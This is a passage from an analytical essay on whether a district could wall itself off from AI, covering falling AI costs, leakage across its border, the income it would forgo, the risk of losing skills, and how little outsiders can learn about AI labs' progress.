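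At first, price might do some of the work that guards can't. A capability that costs more than anyone in the district can afford will stay out whatever the law is. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a capability now costs $R$ times what someone in the district can spend, the wait is

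$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln 13}$$

years. For a capability priced 100 times beyond the district's means, this gives 4.61 / 2.56, or about 1.8 years. For one priced 1,000 times beyond, it gives 2.7 years. The answer isn't very sensitive to the exact rate: if prices fell only fivefold a year, the first wait would be 2.9 years instead of 1.8. Some prices have fallen much faster than the average. By Epoch AI's figures, answering a question at the 75% level on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later, a factor of 750.

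The calculation is for a fixed capability, so in 2028 the district would be getting 2026's AI while the outside had something better. It also uses the prices customers pay, and some of the saving may come from running a model for thousands of customers at once, which a smuggler with one computer could not do. Even so, a rule that relies on AI being expensive would not work for long. If the electricity needed for a given capability fell in step with its price, which is not certain, work that takes a 25-megawatt building today would take less than 5 megawatts in about seven and a half months. The building needed for that work would drop from the edge of Springfield's "large" class to "micro".

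### Text, goods and habits of speech

Some of what crosses the border would be the products of AI rather than AI itself. In March 2026, Kingsland, a Georgia city of 20,000 people, adopted a data-centre ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It restricted where the buildings could go, how they could cool their equipment and how much noise they could make. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the city manager had been using the chatbot for city business since late 2023, and that investigators at the news outlet Transformer obtained 1,974 of his chat logs. ChatGPT also wrote a policy on discrimination from a one-line request, and the council adopted it four days later.

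Both ordinances contained clues that a chatbot had written them. The data-centre ordinance referred to a heavy industrial district that Kingsland's zoning code reportedly does not have, and the one on water pipes included an annual fee that should have been a single payment. The city's water superintendent, a specialist in the subject, had read the water-pipe ordinance before the council voted, but when reporters later asked him about another fee in it, a $50 inspection charge, he didn't recognise it. A border official checking a shipment of textbooks for machine-written text might do no better.

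In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez, Horvát and colleagues (2025) counted words in abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Certain words that chatbots favour had become much more frequent than earlier trends would predict. From this excess, they estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The method only works on large numbers of abstracts together, so it can't identify which ones to stop at the border. A doctor in the enclave who wanted to follow medical research but avoid AI-assisted writing would have had to give up a good part of the literature in 2024, without knowing which part.

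Software raises the same difficulty, and the stakes are higher because a hospital scanner or a water pump runs whatever code its maker sends. The GitHub estimates above suggest that by the end of 2024 AI wrote almost a third of new American code in one popular language, and the share has certainly grown since. No comparable figure exists for physical goods, and it is hard to say what one would count, since an AI system might have suggested the shape of a part, checked the engineer's arithmetic or only translated the instruction leaflet.

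No inspector could stop AI's influence from crossing the border in people's speech. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin analysed about 280,000 academic talks on YouTube and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of the speakers were presumably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write. Others may have picked up the words from colleagues, in which case the influence had reached people who weren't using AI at the time. This would matter little to parents who want their children to learn to write for themselves, but it would matter to a community that hoped to preserve a culture free of machine influence, because every visitor could bring some in.

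### How much leakage is too much

A border with many channels is weaker than any one of them. Suppose that there are ten, that they fail independently, and that each has a 95% chance of holding through a given year. The chance that all ten hold for a year is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

and the chance that all ten hold for ten years is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. To have a 90% chance of getting through the decade without a failure, the district would need each channel to fail no more than about once in 950 years.

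The 95% is only an illustration, and real channels are not independent. If one well-run border service policed all the channels, they would tend to hold or fail together, which raises the chance that none fails. In the extreme case they would behave like a single channel, with a 60% chance of lasting ten years. But falling prices make a constant 95% too high for the later years.

A more serious objection is that the calculation counts any leak as a failure. Japan's restrictions lasted two centuries in spite of the smuggling. A community can tolerate some use of what it refuses, as the Amish do under their rules on technology, and still live differently from its neighbours. If we care about how many people use AI, and not whether anyone does, then a different calculation is more appropriate. Suppose that each year a fraction $a$ of the people who abstain take up AI, and a fraction $r$ of the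 users give it up. The share of users settles where the two flows balance:

$$u = \frac{a}{a + r}$$

If 2% of abstainers start using AI each year and 10% of users stop, the share of users settles at one sixth, or about 33,000 of the district's 200,000 people. Many would still call the district an enclave. If 10% of abstainers start each year instead, half the district ends up using AI, and the border's purpose would be unclear.

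Access alone may not determine $a$. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe a field experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave randomly chosen internet users in China a way round the country's censorship. Access by itself did not make them want more uncensored news, and their habits and opinions changed only when the experimenters also encouraged them to read it. People who have chosen to live without AI might likewise ignore an open channel. But AI would often give its users an advantage over their neighbours, which foreign news does not. If one builder in the district prepares his bids with AI and wins the contracts, the next builder has a reason to start using it too, so $a$ would rise with the number of users.

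How much leakage is tolerable also depends on the danger. For a community worried about its schools or crafts, a thousand secret users are a nuisance. Rollo worries about human extinction, so for him one superintelligence anywhere is too many. The reply that a border can leak without collapsing therefore helps people who want to protect a way of life, but does very little for those who want protection from catastrophe.

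### What a strict border would cost

Mayor Thomson's reasons for the veto were mostly about enforcement. In her statement, published in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to act on them. She was especially troubled by the "potential need to monitor private digital activity". Rollo would answer that he meant to pursue only the companies that deploy superintelligence, and the council had removed the fines for users for that reason. This works as long as there is a company to pursue, but with an open-weight model the city would have only users to monitor.

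Bloomington is unlikely to monitor its residents' internet traffic for chatbots. Three weeks before its superintelligence vote, the city council unanimously banned automated licence-plate readers, along with surveillance cameras whose footage could reach outside agencies, even though local police credited the readers with helping to solve murders and rapes. Isabel Piedmont-Smith, one of the sponsors, accepted that losing the readers was a concern but worried more about what the federal government might do with the footage, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

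A strict enclave would have to inspect connections for VPNs, which companies also use for ordinary security, and search the devices of people coming home. Its inspectors would be going through personal phones, whereas those Bill Joy envisioned for his worldwide ban would mainly have visited laboratories and companies. The cheapest way to examine so much private data would probably be to use an AI system, which would make the enclave dependent on the technology it had rejected.

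The alternative is to restrict only institutions and leave individuals alone. Cate suggested that Bloomington concentrate on matters it could control, such as how the city buys digital technology and how the police use it. An enclave could have its schools, clinics and public offices do without AI, and check this through purchasing records and ordinary supervision. The rule would be easy to break. Kingsland's manager needed only a browser, and Owendoff cites a report that Portland's police and technology staff held at least eight meetings about a use of Copilot that the city had not authorised. But an employer could deal with such a breach by looking at an office computer, without reading anyone's private messages. Residents would have a school and a clinic that mostly work without AI, and would decide for themselves how far to do without it at home.

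## What the isolated side would lose and keep

On the day the mountain district banned AI from its school and clinic, it would still have the same teachers, doctors and equipment, but losses would build up afterwards. The district would miss the improvements that AI brought elsewhere. It might also lose difficult skills, as can happen in a small community that learns mostly from its own members. Economists have tried to estimate the missed progress. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia more than ten thousand years ago.

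### Progress forgone

An economy that adopts AI ten years late could end up with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had, according to *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026). Rafael Latham-Proença, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, was thinking of poor countries, where wages are low and machines are hard to afford, but his reasoning also applies to a place that chooses to hold back from AI.

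He treats an economy as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a person. If machines do a fraction $f$ of the tasks, and the economy has $K$ machines and $L$ workers, its output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

The first bracket is the machinery available for each automated task, and the second is the labour available for each remaining task. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 32%, because people still have to do everything else. If machines do 90% of the tasks, doubling them raises output by 87%, and if they do all of the tasks, it doubles output. A fully automated economy can therefore grow very fast by using its machines to build more machines.

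As machines get cheaper, $f$ rises along an S-curve. Automation is slow at first, speeds up, and slows again when only the hardest tasks are left. In Latham-Proença's central case the whole transition takes 15 years. Machines take over about a quarter of today's human tasks in the first five years, half by the middle of the eighth year and three quarters by the tenth. He converts this share, $u$, into a growth rate $g$ with the formula

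$$g + \delta = (g_0 + \delta)^{1-u}\,(g_{full} + \delta)^{u}$$

where $\delta$ is the 5% of machinery that wears out each year, $g_0$ is today's growth of 2% and $g_{full}$ is growth under full automation. He sets $g_{full}$ at 18%, a figure he borrowed from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Halfway through the transition, growth is 7.7% a year.

A lagging economy goes through the same transition $D$ years later, where $D$ is the time falling machine costs take to offset its disadvantage. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers there, and machine costs halve every three years, $D$ is $3 \times \log_2 10$, or about ten years. Past lags seem similar, since poor countries got the internet, personal computers and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones and then used new technologies less intensively.

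Let $b(t)$ be the extra growth that AI provides in year $t$, $y_0$ the income of an economy that adopts at once, and $y_D$ its income if it adopts $D$ years late. Then

$$\ln\frac{y_0}{y_D} = \int_{t-D}^{t} b(s)\,ds$$

The late adopter is behind by the growth boost that the early adopter received over the most recent $D$ years. By year 25, that is the full 16 percentage points a year for ten years, or 1.6 in log terms, which puts the early adopter ahead by a factor of $e^{1.6}$, or about 4.95. Both paths then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at about five.

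An enclave that never adopts would do worse than a poor country, whose disadvantage shrinks as machines get cheaper, because a ban would keep the enclave behind even as prices fell. For the enclave, the integral in the formula runs from the beginning of the transition and includes the whole boost. The table applies Latham-Proença's equations to both cases, and also to transitions that stop before machines can do everything.

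| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Growth at the end of the transition | Income shortfall after 25 years if adopting 10 years late | Income shortfall after 25 years if never adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% a year | 5.0-fold | 13.7-fold |
| 75% | 12.1% a year | 2.7-fold | 5.4-fold |
| 50% | 7.7% a year | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold |

With full automation, the enclave's shortfall would keep doubling about every four years and reach nearly 70-fold by year 35. The temptation to break the ban would also grow. If machine costs halve every three years and wages stay the same, a task that costs the same by hand or by machine today would cost ten times as much by hand as by machine in a decade.

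The enclave would fall behind without becoming poorer. If its average income started at $50,000 and kept growing at 2% a year, it would reach about $82,000 in 25 years, enough for a comfortable life by present standards. Under the same model, average income would have reached $1.1 million if the enclave had adopted AI at once. A surgeon could multiply her pay by moving to the next town, so the enclave would have to persuade her to stay.

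The model leaves out trade, which could reduce the income lost through isolation. Japan lost at most 8 or 9% of its income by not trading ordinary goods, and an enclave that trades would avoid that loss. It would need something to sell to people with better machines. The economist Alex Imas has suggested that demand in the economy generally may shift towards care, teaching, live performance and other things that people value because a particular human provides them. In Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the post that introduces the model, Latham-Proença expects tourism to be one of the few exports from lagging economies that outsiders want more of. A district that could promise visitors a human cook, guide and musician might do well from tourism, but this seems unlikely to support 200,000 people.

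### If AI adds little to growth

Most economists expect growth far below 18%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. On those figures, an enclave that refused AI for half a century would lose about two years of ordinary growth. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work through modest, substantial and extreme scenarios rather than making a single forecast. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

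Latham-Proença replies that the low forecasts account for regulation and other frictions that could slow automation, whereas he expects 18% if nothing does. He also thinks that people who expected AI to become powerful have predicted the past five years better than the sceptics. That is a fair point about capabilities, but growth depends on much more. He concedes that his argument depends on robots that can do most physical work, from cooking to construction. If machines take over only office work, the acceleration fades early, and a place with plenty of manual workers still has something to offer.

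If the economists' low forecasts are right, isolation would cost little, but there would also be less to isolate from. AI that adds 3.7% to GDP over fifty years has probably not replaced most workers or made it possible for the economy to run without people. The district might still want to keep AI out of the classroom, since a chatbot can spoil a child's essay even if AI adds little to national income. The low forecasts are good news for residents with that kind of concern. Residents who came because they expect superintelligence should plan for an outcome closer to the top row of the table.

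### Medicine

Some of the loss would barely show up in income. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI assistance, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The district's clinic would therefore miss some growths that the next town's clinic would find, and a few of its patients would presumably develop cancer as a result.

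The district could send these patients across the border, or it could keep AI out of its own clinic but accept finished products, such as a drug that AI helped discover. Either choice would recover much of the medical benefit. But residents would then depend on outside AI when their lives were at stake, and some would ask why they should do without it for smaller things.

### How Tasmania may have lost its tools

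People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the sea rose and separated the two with a strait 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several types of net.

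The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks that isolation caused part of this difference. In Tasmania's archaeological record, bone tools become rarer and cruder from about 8,000 years ago and disappear about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools improve slightly. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) explains both changes with a model of how people learn from one another.

Suppose that $N$ people are learning to make a barbed spear, and all of them copy the best maker they know. Copying is difficult, so a typical learner ends up worse than that maker by an amount $\alpha$. But the learners' results vary, with a spread $\beta$, and now and then someone does better than the maker through luck or experiment. The next generation copies that person. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

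$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta(\varepsilon + \ln N)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is about 0.577, a constant that comes from the lopsided distribution (a Gumbel distribution) that Henrich assumed for the learners' results. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having an exceptional person to copy, which increases with $N$ because a larger group is likely to have a better best member. It increases only as a logarithm, since each additional learner is less likely to beat all the others.

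Skill stays level when the two terms cancel, so that $\varepsilon + \ln N = \alpha/\beta$. The number of learners needed to maintain the skill is therefore

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - \varepsilon}$$

For a skill with $\alpha/\beta = 8$, the threshold is $e^{7.423}$, or about 1,700 people. With 4,000 learners the average would improve by about 0.9$\beta$ a generation, while with 1,000 it would fall by about 0.5$\beta$. The threshold rises steeply with difficulty, from about 600 people at a ratio of 7 to about 4,500 at a ratio of 9. A shrinking population should therefore lose its hardest skills and keep, or even improve, its easy ones.

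Henrich estimated that a given skill had 800 to 1,000 learners in Tasmania at European contact. He started from an estimated population of 4,000, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different crafts. He also considered whether Tasmanians had dropped tools because they were not worth making in a cold, wet place, and compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which has a similar climate. The people there had bows, nets, sewn clothing and good canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had never lost touch with the continent to their north.

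In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and Henrich's reading of the archaeology. They argue that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, Tasmania lost a simple skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what Henrich's equation predicts.

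They also doubt that everyone copies the best maker, since children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had partly answered this by calculating that if people copy the best maker only a fraction $p$ of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes $p$ times as fast but the threshold stays the same. But in simulations where learners copy only their parents, or whatever most people do, the link between population and skill disappears. In *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, Baldini (2013) found that population size also matters little when each person can learn from only a small circle. The size of that circle and the accuracy of copying then matter more.

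Comparisons between societies are also divided. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and six of them found no effect. One of the exceptions, *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found simpler tools on islands with fewer people. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and likewise found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations. Mark Collard worked on both this study and the critique of Henrich, so the disagreement is not between two separate groups of researchers who each consider only their own data.

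Even the size of Tasmania's population before contact is uncertain. *Palawa Populations* (2024) quotes nineteenth-century colonists whose estimates ran from 2,000 or 3,000 to 20,000. At the high end, Henrich's method would give at least 4,000 learners, enough to maintain the skill in the example above.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys skills, though the equation is still useful for thinking about a modern enclave. $N$ is the number of people who practise a particular skill, so even a district of 200,000 people could fall below a threshold of 1,700. The district might have 50 doctors who perform colonoscopies and five engineers who can repair the hospital's scanner. Under the equation, the hardest skill that 50 learners can maintain has a ratio of about 4.5.

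These doctors would have textbooks, videos and years of formal training, all of which make copying more accurate and so reduce $\alpha$. They could also visit colleagues elsewhere, as long as those colleagues still practised. If AI took over most colonoscopies outside the district, there would be fewer human experts to learn from, and the pool could shrink to the district's own 50 even if the border stayed open.

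### Long-separated regions

The same rising seas let the economist Michael Kremer compare whole continents. In *Population Growth and Technology*, Kremer (1993) assumes that each person has some chance of inventing something, and that everyone can then use the invention at no extra cost. More people therefore produce faster progress, which feeds more people. If several regions started with the same technology and similar population densities, and then lost contact, the largest should end up the most advanced.

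Kremer compared five regions that had almost no contact with each other from about 10,000 BC until Columbus. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania. Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, came last because its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea surrounded them. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24 for the four regions still inhabited, and one time in 120 for all five.

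The one-in-120 figure is less impressive than it seems, because a large landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. Collins points out another complication in *More people, more ideas*, which is that population and technology each increase the other. Kremer also tried to predict population densities, using assumptions he called heroic. His figure for the Americas was 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the 0.36 that historians estimate. Nobody knows why the people of Flinders Island died out.

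Kremer compared regions that could not exchange ideas at all. An enclave could keep reading foreign journals, and would avoid most of the penalty if it accepted what it found there, including discoveries by AI. If it refused every idea that AI had contributed to, it would be much closer to Tasmania's position, with 200,000 potential inventors while the outside had billions of people and a growing number of machines that also make discoveries.

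### What the district would keep

People outside may lose skills too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the doctors had become used to working with it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, the HMP Global Learning Network reported. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large.

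The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and Scimex reports that they acknowledged this limitation. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed in the clinics over the same months. A later study by Okumura and colleagues points the other way, and the accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. Both results could be correct, since doctors may learn from studying what the AI marks, or may stop looking for themselves and wait for the marks. In one analysis of Italy's ChatGPT ban, inexperienced programmers did better work without the chatbot, which hints at a similar effect.

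If the loss is real, the district's doctors would be better than their neighbours at working without AI, but this would be an advantage only when AI is unavailable. On an ordinary day, the neighbours would use AI and would probably find more adenomas than the district's doctors. If an attack shut down hospital systems or a model proved unreliable, however, the district's doctors could carry on and might even help retrain others. Outsiders could have a reason to pay to preserve these skills, as governments pay for seed banks. But fifty doctors could not staff a country's hospitals, so this backup would work better with many enclaves or large ones.

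Many residents would care more about running their own affairs and understanding the decisions that affect them. Unlike Kingsland's council, which passed ordinances that a chatbot had written, a council in the district would have to draft its own rules. Those rules might be worse, but someone on the council would know the reason for each one.

The income figures leave all this out. Latham-Proença measures welfare by the logarithm of income, so doubling a person's income adds the same welfare whether she starts with $4,200 or $82,000. Someone with $82,000 may reasonably think another doubling matters less than doing work other people need. Butler's professor felt this so strongly that he called a comfortable life under the machines dishonourable. Few people would go that far, but many would give up some income to avoid feeling useless.

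People can also be self-directed while using AI. A patient who knows about a treatment but cannot have it has less control over her life, and a person with a good AI tutor may come to understand more for herself. The case for isolation is much stronger for the adults who choose it than for their children. The children might grow up better able to write and reason unaided, but they might also reach eighteen with little experience of the tools that employers outside expect them to use. The district could let them leave freely and help them catch up, but it would then need teachers who knew AI well.

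## What each side cannot see of the other

The district's council would need such people too, to help it assess the machines next door. At first they would be easy to find, because many residents would have used AI until the week of the ban and a few might have helped build it. But their knowledge would quickly go out of date, and nobody in the district would be doing the work that refreshes it.

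Japan's shogunate could rely on Dutch merchants for foreign news for two centuries partly because they described wars, kings and ships, which its officials already understood. People who have withdrawn from a research field would find reports about it much harder to follow.

### Why it takes research to follow research

The standard account of this difficulty comes from two economists who were studying ordinary companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a company does research partly to discover things and partly so that it can understand what others discover. They called the ability to understand and use other people's findings absorptive capacity. In their model, a company's technical knowledge $z$ is

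$$z = M + \gamma(M)\,(\theta R + T)$$

where $M$ is its own research, $R$ is its competitors' research, $\theta$ is the fraction of that research that becomes available to others, and $T$ is knowledge from universities, government laboratories and the like. The remaining term, $\gamma$, is the share of all this outside knowledge that the company can absorb. It lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on $M$.

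Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = M/(M + \beta)$, where $\beta$ measures how hard the field is to learn. The district does 1 unit of AI research, 1,000 units are available from outside, and $\beta$ is 9. The district then absorbs a tenth of what is available and has 101 units of knowledge. If it halves its own research, its knowledge falls to about 53 units. If it stops, it has none, because it loses the 100 units it absorbed from others along with its own. Its knowledge also falls, more gradually, if the field gets harder. With $\beta$ at 99, the district would have only 11 units even if it never cut its research.

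The formula does not account for memory, and people do not forget everything on the day they stop. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, describe how the loss builds up over time and can lead to what they call lockout. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new findings there, however valuable they become. It no longer recognises the signs that it should start again, and starting again costs more the longer it waits.

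The data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American companies in the mid-1970s. If companies do research in order to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to use, and broadly they did. Research spending rose more with the importance of basic sciences, whose findings take more work to apply, than with that of applied sciences. Computer science was an exception among the applied fields, perhaps because it was moving so fast. The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how much any company had absorbed. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (Aghion, 2015) extends the idea to whole countries and to whether they converge or drift apart. Applying it to a society that refuses a technology on purpose goes further beyond the data, because the companies studied all wanted to learn.

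The model also allows for knowledge that takes no expertise to use, and doing one's own research makes no difference to using it. The district's nurses could give a new vaccine without knowing how an AI system had designed it. But they could not judge whether to trust it, because that takes expertise, as does most of what the council would need to know about AI.

If the council heard that a company across the border had trained a system that improves its own training code, it would struggle to tell whether this was a reason to evacuate or a product launch. People who follow AI for a living find such questions hard, and they have more information than the council would. METR had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating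 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI).

A council would also have to sort harmless discoveries from dangerous ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had written. Among them was a faster way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), an operation that takes up most of the world's computing. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* suggests that this result could matter most, but that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice. Someone has to know the subject to see that both statements are true. A council without such a person could be consistent by banning everything, but it would then reject cures as well as weapons.

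### Crumbs from the table

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined an extreme version of this situation in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story for the journal *Nature*. He wrote it as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. The leading scientists are now metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. They share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human journals print translations, which puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

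Some human scientists have left the field, and the rest have become interpreters. One group deciphers metahuman papers, and experiments have recently confirmed its interpretation of some ten-year-old ones. Another takes metahuman devices apart to learn what physics they rely on. A third is trying to work out from a distance what a huge collider under the Gobi Desert is doing. The portable neutrino detector this group uses is also a metahuman device, which no human fully understands.

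The editor remains cheerful. He thinks humans are in no danger because there is plenty for everyone and no sign of competition. Humans may even notice uses for metahuman science that metahumans miss, since metahumans' advantages tend to make them "unaware of our concerns". His example is a therapy that would let ordinary adults upgrade their minds gradually, which metahumans might never think to look for.

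Chiang's humans own metahuman gadgets, and some have metahuman children, so they are not isolated. They have still lost track of science because they cannot take part in it, which makes the story a warning to anyone who thinks an open border would be enough. The editor's reassurance that the collider's owners mean no harm is also weak, because people who cannot tell what the collider is for can hardly judge its owners' intentions.

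But Chiang simply assumed that superhuman science would be too hard to explain. Is it?

### Mathematics that people could still follow

Mathematics is the best place to look, because AI is already ahead of people there on some problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) settled two questions that had been open for decades, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ numbers. The APSP problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places, which takes about $n^3$ steps. Many computer scientists had assumed that neither exponent could be lowered, and had used that assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of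 a million numbers, this saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the discovery matters for theory but will not make computers faster in practice.

Earlier researchers had shown that a solver for a third problem would also solve these two. In that problem, someone multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers but wants only some of the entries in the result. Standard fast methods compute all the entries. The new algorithm adapts one such method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips the operations that would contribute only to unwanted entries.

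Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from different algebraic identities, and failed. Vassilevska Williams had also helped to prove some of the links between the problems. Their years of research on the same problem gave them the absorptive capacity to understand Claude's answer and see what it had done differently. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm and drew out more consequences, including a faster way to compare branching structures such as folded RNA. Claude then checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

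A mathematician in the district could read their paper too, provided she had the same training. But her students would have to spend years on problems that machines outside the district might solve in an afternoon. Some would surely do it for love of the subject, while others would leave, like the scientists in Chiang's story.

That case is reassuring, but it involved an algorithm that its human editors describe as simple. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis a month later was a harder test. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered Claude towards a promising setting, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" in the announcement, which thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Volunteers confirmed the proof with Lean. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, the compressed version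 still ran to 300,000 lines of code, or 76,000 with extreme effort, and leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it. People know that the proof is correct but don't yet know very well why it works, though Alpöge expects others to simplify it a great deal.

This helps an isolated society because Lean isn't an AI system, and the district could use it to check a proof from someone it didn't trust at all. A mathematician would still have to read the statement of the theorem to make sure the proof establishes what its sender claims. But few of the council's questions are theorems, and a formal proof can't show, for example, that a company will stay out of the valley.

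Volume is another obstacle. OpenAI's model used about three hours of computing, on average, for each solution it found. Three manuscripts have since been withdrawn, and a person who spent a month on each of the remaining 719 would need about 60 years.

This autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain problems are. Russell Impagliazzo, a computer scientist who helped formulate it, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution. With AI, he thinks, the nearest substitute is access to the model. An enclave would have the proofs but not that access. He also suspects that people may be needed to verify and explain the results only until next year's systems arrive.

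### What outsiders can see of Anthropic

AI companies do not publish most of what they know about their own systems, and outsiders must do a lot of work to learn even a little. METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on an assessment of Anthropic, which found progress running at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In return, the company could remove anything it liked from the public version of the report, which ran to about 100 pages. According to thezvi, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

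METR could say that passages were missing and whether its findings depended on them. Beyond that, readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They also could not have worked out from public evidence whether progress was speeding up. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The case for a steady acceleration rests on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down, which a worried neighbour would most want to read.

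Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason has some merit. People who fear AI should want those details kept secret, although the secrecy also prevents them from seeing the danger.

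Checking a company's promises takes similar access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic concluded that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that came out later, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration of AI development. A reader in the mountain district would have had only the public version.

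A reader in the next town would share this ignorance, so isolation did not cause it. The district might even find it easier to be blunt, because it needs nothing from the companies, whereas METR takes no payment for its work but relies on them for access. Still, the next town has programmers who use the released models every day and would notice a change. Its residents also vote for legislators who could demand the full report, as thezvi urges Congress to do.

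Leaks and spies have often filled in what companies and governments leave out, but they may become rarer. Suppose that $k$ people know an important secret and each has a probability $p$ of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it gets out within the year is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 0.5%, the chance is over 99% with 1,000 people and under 10% with 20. As AI systems take over the research, fewer people need to know how it works, and a foreign government has fewer employees to recruit. The AI systems might be easier to keep quiet than an industry of people who change jobs and go to conferences. They might also be better at defending their computers against theft.

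Outsiders find it harder to keep up when a technology advances quickly. If human engineers need 18 months to take a product apart and understand it, and its makers are advancing ten times as fast as people used to, the engineers will finish behind by what used to be 15 years of progress.

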